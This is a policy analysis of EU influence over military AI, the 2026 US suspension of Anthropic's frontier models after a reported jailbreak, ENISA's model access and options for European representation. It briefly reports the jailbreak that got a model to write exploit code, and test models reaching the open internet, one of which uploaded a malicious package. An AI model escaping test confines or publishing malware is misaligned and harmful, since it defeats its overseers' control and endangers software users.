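The Union has more influence over military AI through its budget than through its place in any of these forums. It spent €90 million on a first trial programme for defence research between 2017 and 2019, and set aside €500 million for developing equipment in 2019 and 2020. The European Defence Fund then received about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. The fund supports joint projects by companies and institutes from several countries, including AI for analysing sensor data, cyber defence and uncrewed vehicles. It reserves between 4% and 8% of its budget for disruptive technologies.

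In 2025 the Council created SAFE, a much larger scheme that can lend governments up to €150 billion to buy military equipment, with AI among the eligible categories. The Commission has also proposed €131 billion for defence, security and space in the Union's budget for 2028 to 2034.

Unlike the EU's statements in Geneva, which are non-binding, the Defence Fund's rule on autonomous weapons binds applicants for its funding. Article 10 of the 2021 regulation that set up the fund bars it from paying for the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack human targets. The fund may still pay for early-warning systems and defences against such weapons.

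The ban covers only strikes against people, so a drone that attacks only empty vehicles or other drones could qualify. It also requires only the possibility of control, which an army might build into a weapon but seldom use. The Red Cross wants states to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans. Still, the governments and the European Parliament together wrote a legal limit on autonomous weapons in 2021, five years before the parties to the CCW agreed even to draft an instrument.

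Supporters of a stronger European role can argue from this that the Union's funding should give it a voice in the talks. The Commission writes the calls for proposals and decides which projects receive grants, so its officials already judge whether a design leaves room for human control. If the states in Geneva agree on a different test for human control, the Union may have to change its own rule, and companies may have to redesign systems it helped fund. Given this practical interest, it seems odd for the Union to speak only after the parties have finished.

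The opposing argument is about who is accountable when people die. Germany needs the Bundestag's approval to send armed forces into combat, and the French parliament must vote if an operation abroad lasts more than four months. Voters can remove the politicians who made these decisions. The European Parliament has no power to deploy or withdraw soldiers, and no commissioner has to explain a failed strike to the families of the dead. In neutral countries such as Austria and Ireland, a common European position on how armies fight could also look like a military alliance that voters never chose.

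The legal basis of the fund supports this second view. The Union finances it under its powers over industry and research, and does not own the weapons that result. The governments accepted European money for their defence industries partly because they kept military command. Some would probably prefer to do without the grants if each one gave the Union a claim to speak on the use of force. Funding has also not earned the Union a better seat so far. It has helped to finance the promotion of the CCW under a 2021 Council decision, listed in the EEAS's *Annex to 2024 EU WMD Strategy Implementation Progress Report* (2025), but still speaks at its meetings as an observer.

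The argument about accountability is convincing for decisions to use force, but much less so for how companies design and test weapons with European money. A commissioner can be held to account for a grant because the European Parliament can question it, auditors can examine it, and the Commission can refuse the next one. The Union could explain its funding rule to the new experts' group in Geneva, describe how it checks human control in a proposed design, and publish what it has learned from rejected applications, as far as secrecy allows. This would not need a vote in the CCW or new powers under the EU treaties, and it would be a more specific contribution than a sentence that 27 governments can interpret differently.

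## Access to American frontier models and security warnings in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to shut all foreigners out of its two most advanced models. The department sent the order in a letter to the company, outside any forum in which Europeans have a seat. The European Union therefore had no chance to speak, as it can in the Geneva weapons talks once the states have finished. Most access returned within three weeks, but governments argued for the rest of the year over which allies may use such models and how soon. In December, two American companies disclosed that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and had already told the US government.

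### Why defenders want early access

A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so a head start of a few weeks can be valuable to defenders. They can use the time to report flaws to the software's maker, which writes a patch (a correction) for users to install before anyone attacks.

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament in July that advanced models can build an attack tool in minutes or hours, and much more cheaply than trained people can (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*). American security agencies had said in June that Anthropic's Mythos model took only a few hours to find exploitable flaws in highly sensitive US government systems.

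Europe has many software vulnerabilities to fix. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an industry report in which 98% of codebases contained open-source components. In critical infrastructure industries, about 80% of codebases had a high-risk or critical vulnerability. The plan also warns that AI's ability to find vulnerabilities is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which favours attackers. Early access to a model therefore gives defenders time, but they still have to write and install the patches.

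### Project Glasswing and the offer to ENISA

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but limited access to Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use the model to find and patch flaws before attackers find them. About 40 organisations took part, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but none were from the European Union, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). The first users were mainly American companies, banks and government agencies, though Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

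The Union then lobbied for access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

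Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and soon afterwards offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. The Union first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides also had to settle how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see while European bodies used the model, heise online reports. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer but said Mythos was "not one off" and more powerful models were coming, according to Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

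On 2 June, Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the White House issued an executive order on frontier AI the same day. The order created a voluntary arrangement under which the US government can examine the most capable models before any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models it covers. According to War on the Rocks, the government may have up to 30 days with a model before its release, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power.

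### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Export controls can cover foreigners inside the country because US law may treat giving them controlled technology as an export. This was the first known American use of such controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

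Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. European customers who had built Fable 5 into their software had to change to another model or go without one.

The letter referred to technologies essential to US national security but did not explain the specific concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

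The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the cause of the order as hotly debated and mentions a competing claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. If the claim is true, the order had as much to do with who controls exports as with a technical fault. The government has not published the letter, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

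Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it also reported that the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

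Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

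Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Although the formal controls had ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners, American and foreign, could have the model. OpenAI was under no export order, but at the government's request it first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The general release was approved on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By mid-July the White House was deciding which companies got new models from both developers, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

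### The case for restricting access, and its cost to allies

The US government had serious reasons to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that probably no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Officials who hear that someone has bypassed the safeguards cannot know within a few hours how much the method unlocks. If they wait, criminals may copy an attack tool that the government cannot recall, whereas it can reverse a suspension later.

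Later events made this caution look more reasonable. In September, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, The Next Web reports. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of clear authority from Congress. Anthropic likewise wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

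The design of the order is harder to defend. It sorted users by nationality rather than by risk, so a French hospital's security team was treated the same as a hostile intelligence service, while an American criminal could in theory have kept using Fable 5. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom had built the models and could have helped repair the safeguards.

Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. Critics called the order self-defeating because it had weakened collective defence, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Allies run much of the same software as the United States, so a flaw that a European team finds and reports can lead to a patch that protects American systems too. Attackers still had other tools, and the German Marshall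 Fund cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. War on the Rocks adds that each unpredictable pause may push foreign companies and governments towards those models.

The suspension probably did little direct damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few defenders could have come to depend on it, and the German Marshall Fund cites no attack that succeeded because it was unavailable. The Fund also found that trust between European and American cyber specialists remained strong. Critics have a better argument in the longer delay for Mythos 5, since that was the version meant for defenders. Banks and power companies also have less reason to build their security around an American model they could lose overnight.

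### The search for trusted-partner status

On 17 June, five days after the order, von der Leyen and the G7 leaders had lunch at Évian with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They did not discuss the order, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive on access, according to RUSI. The company heads called for a US-led coalition to set binding rules for frontier AI, including on access to models.

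That day, *Posljednjeg dana G7 europski lideri i američki direktori razgovarali o ključnoj temi* (Badanjak, 2026) reported that the Union wanted a "trusted partners" model for access to advanced AI. The two sides mean different things by the phrase. In the American arrangements, a trusted partner is usually an organisation, such as a company with important software to protect, that the developer selects and the government knows about. If Washington approves a German bank, the bank gets access to a model, but Germany gains no right to the next one. The Union wanted allies themselves to have trusted status.

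Access to American models came up again before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. The United States had alternated between cutting allies off and widening their access through Glasswing. According to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), frustrated allied governments began building their own military AI while still demanding access to the American models. Only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate Mythos early. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they moved first.

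Stanciuc expected the summit's official business to barely mention the dispute. Governments may well have preferred to discuss it privately, since they were also negotiating with President Trump about their defence. NATO as an organisation later got a place in Glasswing, which had grown to about 200 participants by September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. This helps NATO's own defenders but does not settle what access its members may have. The EU, which has no seat in NATO, could not rely on the alliance to negotiate for it.

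### The July action plan

The Commission published its action plan on AI and cybersecurity on 7 July, the day the Ankara summit opened. In the plan, it complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether Europeans can use the most advanced models. It accepts that companies may have good safety reasons for limiting access, but objects that they seldom explain how they choose who gets it.

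Its main answer is a "European Blueprint for structured access", due in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission and ENISA are to write criteria for each type of organisation that might need a model, from national authorities to power companies and researchers. The criteria would include security requirements to keep careless users from leaking what the model finds. The Blueprint is also supposed to give the Union early notice of companies' access programmes and let European organisations with access share what they learn.

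In direct response to the June order, the plan calls for the Blueprint to include contingency measures in case a company or "a third-country authority" restricts or withdraws a model. It leaves the details for later. Europeans could, for instance, keep a second model ready or move urgent work to an open model that they run on their own computers. Neither would match Mythos 5, but a power company that had tested a substitute in advance would lose less time in another suspension. The Commission will also explore joint purchasing, which could give European buyers more bargaining power with suppliers.

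ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to build a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. Organisations would use it to try out AI on simulated networks, so that a mistake would not damage a real hospital or power station. They would have to arrange their own access to each model and pay their own costs. If the US government cut off access to a model, the platform would still work with others but could not replace the missing one.

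The plan also promises that in 2027 the EU will gain the capacity to test models for cyber and other serious risks before release. This matters because most leading organisations that do such testing are outside the Union. But companies dispute whether the AI Act applies before a model reaches the market, and Bertuzzi notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to work with Britain's institute because it has no regulatory power.

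Critics saw the plan as paperwork, since it consists largely of recommendations and the Blueprint will place no new duties on companies. The criticism is fair on access, because the Commission cannot order the US government to let a model leave the country. Even if the Commission used its power to demand access under the AI Act, an American company could face a European fine for refusing or violate American export controls by complying, and it would probably obey its own government.

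The parts of the plan that do not depend on Washington may be more useful. ENISA is to help volunteers maintain important open-source software by matching them with sponsors who can supply skilled staff or AI tools. Many of these improvements would be useful whichever models attackers have. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe depends on others less for models than for the infrastructure they run on, and a testing platform will not change that quickly.

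### Brussels, London and the newest models

The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Negotiations had continued all summer, although some earlier reports said the agency had access in July. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to disagreement over the type and scope of access, which the American restrictions then complicated. Washington was only partly responsible for the delay, because meeting the Union's own need for a secure arrangement also took time.

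OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster than Anthropic did, within about a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The agency had already received a version of GPT-5.6 for cybersecurity, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). The contrast suggests that the companies still had some discretion, although the restrictions on Mythos 5 had made Anthropic's position more difficult.

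ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, so its work differs from an investigation under the AI Act. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of the model ENISA is testing. If it is a version with stronger safeguards, ENISA's results may not show everything the underlying model can do.

Anthropic had meanwhile produced a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute received. The British institute had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original. The White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received a model.

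This claim is narrower than the one behind the June order, and more convincing. If a new model can break into US government networks, the government has good reason to repair them before more people get the model. But the same reasoning applies to European networks, which would get less time for repairs. A short American review followed by prompt sharing would serve both sides fairly well, while a long one would leave allies to defend themselves with older models.

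The request worried British officials, even though the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had just travelled to New York to promote the institute as a leader in AI safety. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that in October the Trump administration again allowed American developers to give Britain early access for safety testing.

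No public agreement appears to give the Union or its member states a status comparable to Britain's. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the American framework completed in August remains unpublished, and that it was still unclear in mid-October whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain therefore has no published right either, only permission that Washington can withdraw.

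The Commission negotiated the Union's access to Mythos with Anthropic, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received the model. Because the offer came from a company rather than another country, the Commission had no obvious need for the two-step approval that governs its political texts. Britain deals with Washington and the companies through its own institute. France and Germany might prefer to do the same, but neither appears to have announced a separate arrangement for Mythos. If they obtained one, their security agencies could learn more than ENISA, while countries with smaller agencies would still depend on what ENISA could share.

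ENISA also needs staff to use what it receives. The Next Web describes it as a small agency for such demanding work, with two advanced models to test at almost the same time. More access will be less useful if the agency cannot examine the models quickly or get its findings to the organisations that must install the patches.

### The cryptography warnings of December

Similar questions arose over information about a threat to encryption. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other American agencies called for a rapid upgrade of the encryption protecting digital systems. The NSA described recent discoveries by AI companies as a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies supported the call.

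Encryption relies on mathematical problems that a computer cannot solve in a useful time without the right key. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that encryption now uses. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which use different mathematics designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

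They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Their statement does not mention telling any other government.

No public source says whether ENISA, the Commission or any member state's agency received a briefing before the announcement. Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026) reports that on 3 December Regnier said Europe shared the American concerns and assessment, and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told companies and authorities to move promptly to quantum-resistant cryptography. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called for urgent action, in line with its existing timetable for the change. The Commission and the BSI could both have based their statements on the public warning alone. Regnier did not say whether anyone had told the Commission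 what the weaknesses were.

The timing makes his answer harder to interpret. When he spoke, Anthropic had published its results on post-quantum mathematics, and press reports linked the American warning to them. Two days later, the companies said the government had been referring to other findings they had not published. The Commission may have known this already, or it may have been reacting to the wrong discovery. Intelligence services also brief each other in secret, so French or German officials could have known much more than their governments said.

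There are sound reasons to tell few people. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leak could help criminals or hostile states attack systems that nobody has yet upgraded. A government can also start moving to post-quantum cryptography, the general remedy for everyone, without knowing the exact weakness.

A briefed government can still respond better because it knows which systems to change first. If the weakness affected one common type of digital signature, for example, officials could replace that before spending money on less urgent upgrades. Regnier pointed to an agreement to protect high-risk European systems by the end of 2030, while OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. Without details of the weakness, European officials cannot easily judge whether their later deadline is still safe.

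They have recent reason to care about such delays, since an AI-assisted cyberattack campaign targeted the Commission itself in October, as Bangla Mirror News reports. Washington could have given ENISA and the national agencies a restricted version of the warning, naming the affected algorithms but not the method of attack. This version might have leaked, but it would have let the agencies start with the systems most in danger.

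## Proposals for European representation and what each would require

The US government heard about the December cryptography weaknesses first, and no European body had a recognised right to be told next. One remedy would be a common seat, with a single delegation representing all 27 EU countries as a full member of a security forum. European politicians and researchers disagree about whether this would help, and few supporters have said who should hold the seat.

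### Arguments for a common seat

A developer could ignore a request from Malta or Latvia, but leaving the whole EU market would be expensive. More than 100 experts who advised the AI Office on frontier AI in 2026 saw substantial leverage in the Union's market size, regulatory strength and industrial base, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). They were discussing how to secure access to foreign models, but a government that wants early warnings is bargaining for something similar.

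*The geopolitics of AGI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, argues that this leverage is probably limited in practice. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has roughly 75%, and European models are six to twelve months behind. Partners may also refuse to share very powerful AI whatever Europe offers. Carrying out a threat to close the market would hurt the many European firms that already build on American models.

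Legal power is a better argument for the Commission in particular, since no national government can supervise the models themselves. Von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September that the AI Act gives Europe standing to lead international work, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). By October the Commission had sent companies more than 30 requests for information. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate its model, as Mondaq explains.

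An anonymous EU official says in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Union may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology. The reach of those powers is also in dispute. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, say the rules do not cover research and testing. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says they can apply "starting from the testing phase" if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. If he is right, the Commission has a much stronger claim to speak about unreleased models than the Act's exemption for research suggests. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

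Hungary's technology minister has argued that European countries achieve far more together than separately, and smaller countries have reason to agree. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026), a study for the think tanks CERRE and the Atlantic Council, describes a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Greece, Portugal, Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania faced stricter licensing than other EU members, although they had vigorously supported many American security initiatives. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025. A common delegation could have objected for all six countries and pointed out that the tiers divided the EU's single market.

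Small countries can also act effectively on their own. Finland helped launch the September Call and won support for it from large countries such as Germany and Spain, which might have taken much longer if Finland had first needed agreement from all 27 EU member states.

The Commission argued for common export controls on the grounds that "the lack of a common EU voice exposes individual Member States to geopolitical pressures". The United States, for example, pressed the Netherlands to stop the chip-equipment maker ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Washington reportedly threatened to use a rule that lets it control foreign products made with American technology.

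A common seat would not prevent that kind of pressure, because the US government could still contact the Dutch government, which issues the licences, directly. Some member states want licensing to remain a national decision. Calcara and Meyers quote governments as saying that "the Commission has no role to play" in export controls, but the news article they cite was about arms exports, so the remark may not have been about chipmaking machines.

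### Arguments against it

Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own AI safety and security institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) defends this choice because each member state remains responsible for its national security. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union's market and by harm that can spread widely. A model that could help someone disable one country's ageing railway signals might therefore alarm that country's government much more than the AI Office.

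This is a good reason for Germany to have its own testers, but a weaker reason to deny Europe a common delegation. Pralle and colleagues want both national capacity and cooperation at EU level. They also concede that Germany will depend substantially on what foreign institutes choose to share until its own institute is fully built. Countries with no institute will depend on others for longer.

Concerns about secrecy are harder to answer. According to Calcara and Meyers, the United States worries that some EU countries are less rigorous than others in monitoring and enforcing technology controls. An American official who trusts the German government but not another member state's will hesitate to share a warning with a body that reports to both. The EU could limit each warning to a few named readers, but a government without access would have to accept a European position without seeing the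 evidence for it, and on a security question it might well refuse.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, has complained that the Commission's working methods do not suit fast-changing events. National governments have also been slow. They had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act at home, but 16 of the 27 were still late in November 2026, according to a Politico report carried by mitk.am. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had chosen no authority, and the other ten had made only a provisional decision. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the late governments.

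These authorities mostly supervise applications of AI, so their absence does not stop the AI Office from testing a frontier model. Naming an authority can also require a new law, while a minister can answer an urgent call within the hour, so the missed deadlines are poor evidence of how a government would behave in an emergency. They matter more for any plan that relies on 27 national bodies working together.

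The last objection is duplication. The German government says its institute should complement the AI Act's arrangements without repeating them, and a new European body could compete with the German institute for the same few specialists. At least two people left the AI Office for Britain's institute in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Some duplication is useful, however, because a second team can catch the first one's mistakes. Tests can easily go wrong, as the faulty puzzles in the testing network's 2025 exercise showed.

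### Five possible forms

The simplest option would be for **the Commission to represent the Union alone**, as it does in the Council of Europe's convention. Von der Leyen has come closest to proposing this, by committing the EU in September to work with Canada, Britain and other partners on evaluating and verifying models, early warning and AI security. She did not say national governments should stay out, and nobody seems to have suggested that the Commission alone should receive secret warnings.

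The Commission would need the Council's approval for any text it signed, and it could promise nothing on behalf of intelligence services. Governments have also been wary of giving the AI Office too much power. Stieffatre's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that, during the 2026 revision of the AI Act, governments circulated a draft that risked taking away some of the Office's freedoms in exchange for a firmer basis for its investigations.

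In one arrangement, **the Commission sits beside member states**, as it already does in the international testing network and the G7. Germany is in effect proposing more of this. Its joint statements with Britain and France indicate that the German institute should join the network, which would give EU members and institutions three seats there. This arrangement needs no new law, but the Commission and member states need to agree on who says what. Otherwise, a partner can choose to deal with the European delegation it likes best.

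Nobody appears to have proposed that **a small group of capitals should act with the EU** on AI, but there is a precedent on Ukraine. At the Dublin meeting in November, leaders agreed that the EU institutions and the "E5" countries (usually France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom) would form Europe's team for peace negotiations, according to The Brussels Times. Britain would be valuable in an AI group because its institute has the best access to unreleased models. The Netherlands, which controls exports of ASML's machines, would be missing.

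A group like this needs the consent of the countries it leaves out. They may consent for peace talks, where the members' armies and money matter a great deal, but not for warnings about software that every country uses.

**A European AI security institute separate from the regulator** would address companies' fear of sharing confidential information with an office that can fine them. The nearest official proposal is the testing capacity that the European Commission promised for 2027 in its July action plan. The Commission would set it up through a call for proposals. The new body would produce early warning signals but would not certify that models comply with the law.

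The separation is only partial. The Commission expects the new body to support the AI Office's regulatory work, and under the EU's Code of Practice developers must give the Office any reports they have from outside evaluators. If a company let the new body test its model, the regulator would soon have the results. The plan also gives the body no diplomatic role. An institute with its own legal personality and a right to represent Europe would probably need a law passed by Parliament and the Council. For comparison, the AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption.

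The fifth form is **a network of national institutes with a common delegate**. Uuk reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Grimm argues in *Getting frontier access* that the new national institutes could connect European governments with American frontier companies and secure access to their models. Neither Virkkunen nor Grimm calls for one delegate to speak for all the institutes, and there seems to be no public proposal for one.

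France and Germany have institutes, but most member states have nothing comparable. A national institute can also have the problem of being tied to a regulator. Germany's has started inside two authorities with enforcement powers, its cybersecurity office and its network agency. Pralle and colleagues warn that companies may fear the network agency will use their disclosures to ask the Commission to act against them. They suggest that the institute give these authorities only general findings about risks, without details about particular developers.

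### Staff and money

Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a lower count of 36 people for the unit in July, and The New Indian Express gave about 125 for the whole Office in October. The counts may differ because they come from different dates or leave out different kinds of staff.

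A seat in a security forum would take up a noticeable share of the safety unit's staff. Keeping one expert on duty at all times means covering 168 hours a week, which requires more than four full-time jobs, or about a tenth of the unit, before allowing for illness and holidays. The same unit has to read developers' risk reports, prepare requests for information and take part in joint tests.

In November 2025 the AI Office planned to hire 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Eight think tanks have asked for an enforcement team of 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Even if the Commission agreed, most of those people would arrive after the next one to two years, which the AI Office's experts consider decisive.

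The AI Office also has less money than its British counterpart. Transformer reported in 2025 that the Office had €46.5 million, while the British institute had started with £100 million. The institute now receives £66 million a year, according to Pralle and colleagues, and proposals for a German institute range from €60 million to at least €75 million. These sums cover different periods, and the AI Office also has a law to enforce, but they suggest that one serious national institute costs more each year than the Office's reported budget.

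Salaries may matter as much as the total budget. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023. They recommend that Germany set up its institute as a state-owned company, which could get permission to pay above the usual federal rates. Moving a European institute out of the Commission would not by itself allow higher pay, because EU agencies normally follow the same staff rules as the Commission.

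For now the AI Office buys some of its expertise. It has hired the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and the French laboratory LNE to model cyber risks, develop evaluation tools and carry out assessments on request, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. This is faster than recruiting, but it means a partner's secrets pass through more organisations before reaching the official who has to act on them. LNE also belongs to INESIA, the French institute, so it now works for both the EU regulator and a body led by France's defence secretariat.

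### Greece's offer of computing power

Dimitris Papastergiou, Greece's digital minister, proposed to the other telecoms ministers on 1 December that the AI Office use the computing power of the EU's AI Factories, publicly supported sites where researchers and start-ups develop and test models. The Office could then check a model's safeguards without relying on the company's assurances, according to Newsit. Papastergiou said governments cannot let technology companies decide how much risk societies should bear.

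Tests need a lot of computing power. The 2025 joint exercise allowed up to almost 3 billion tokens on the hacking puzzles for one model with one group of settings, and each change of settings adds more.

The Factories would help most with openly released models, which the AI Office can copy and run itself. Developers of closed models usually keep them on their own servers and let testers send requests. European computers could then run the simulated networks that an agent attacks and the models that grade its answers, but not the model under test. For that, the Office would need a copy of the model, which is what thieves most want and developers are least likely to hand over. Greece's proposal would therefore add less to the testing of unreleased American models, the case that matters most for early warning.

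It still seems worth doing, because the Office would have its own equipment for the rest of the work. ENISA's planned testing platform will not meet this need, because the Commission intends it for testing defensive uses of AI, not for judging whether models comply with the AI Act. The Office would need reserved time on the Factories' machines and a secure section closed to other users.

Greece also chose sites that already exist. The Union is planning seven much larger "gigafactories", at a cost of about €30 billion, but in late October the body in charge extended the bidding deadline for the second time. It wanted to let governments finish their budget procedures, mitk.am reports. Greece will hold the Council's presidency in the second half of 2027, when it could put its proposal back on the agenda.

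These proposals would not make Europe independent of American technology. The EU has some of the world's fastest public supercomputers, but they run on Japanese and American systems, according to *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026).

### Secrets and clearances

The Union already has rules for classified information, mainly a Council decision of 2013 and a Commission decision of 2015. They set four levels, from "restricted" to "top secret". To read anything above the lowest level, an official must hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. National authorities vet the officials, so the Commission cannot clear its own experts quickly. Offices and computers must also meet security standards, and a contractor such as Capgemini would need its own approval before handling secret files.

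The Union has also had agreements on exchanging classified information with the United States since 2007 and with Britain since 2021. The recipient may not pass information on, or use it for another purpose, without the sender's consent. A foreign government could therefore send the Commission a classified test result and forbid it to use the result in a case against the company.

This reduces the regulator problem for warnings from governments, but not for companies' voluntary disclosures. It also depends on people behaving as the rules intend. An official who has read a warning cannot forget it when drafting the next request for information to the same company. Partners would believe the promise only if the unit, which has about 40 people, assigned different staff to handle warnings and to draft requests.

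The Commission does not appear to publish how many AI Office staff hold a clearance, so this requirement is hard to judge from outside. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research to rank the work that AI security needs. Respondents ranked trusted channels for sharing information about threats and incidents second. They also wanted governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI laboratories and to adapt staff vetting to the most sensitive AI work. Some of the study's contributors work for companies that sell security services, but information sharing is not those companies' main product.

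The obstacles to exchanging classified papers with NATO would remain under all five forms. A national institute in a NATO country could receive such a paper through its own government, but it could not simply forward it to the AI Office.

### What Europe can offer in return

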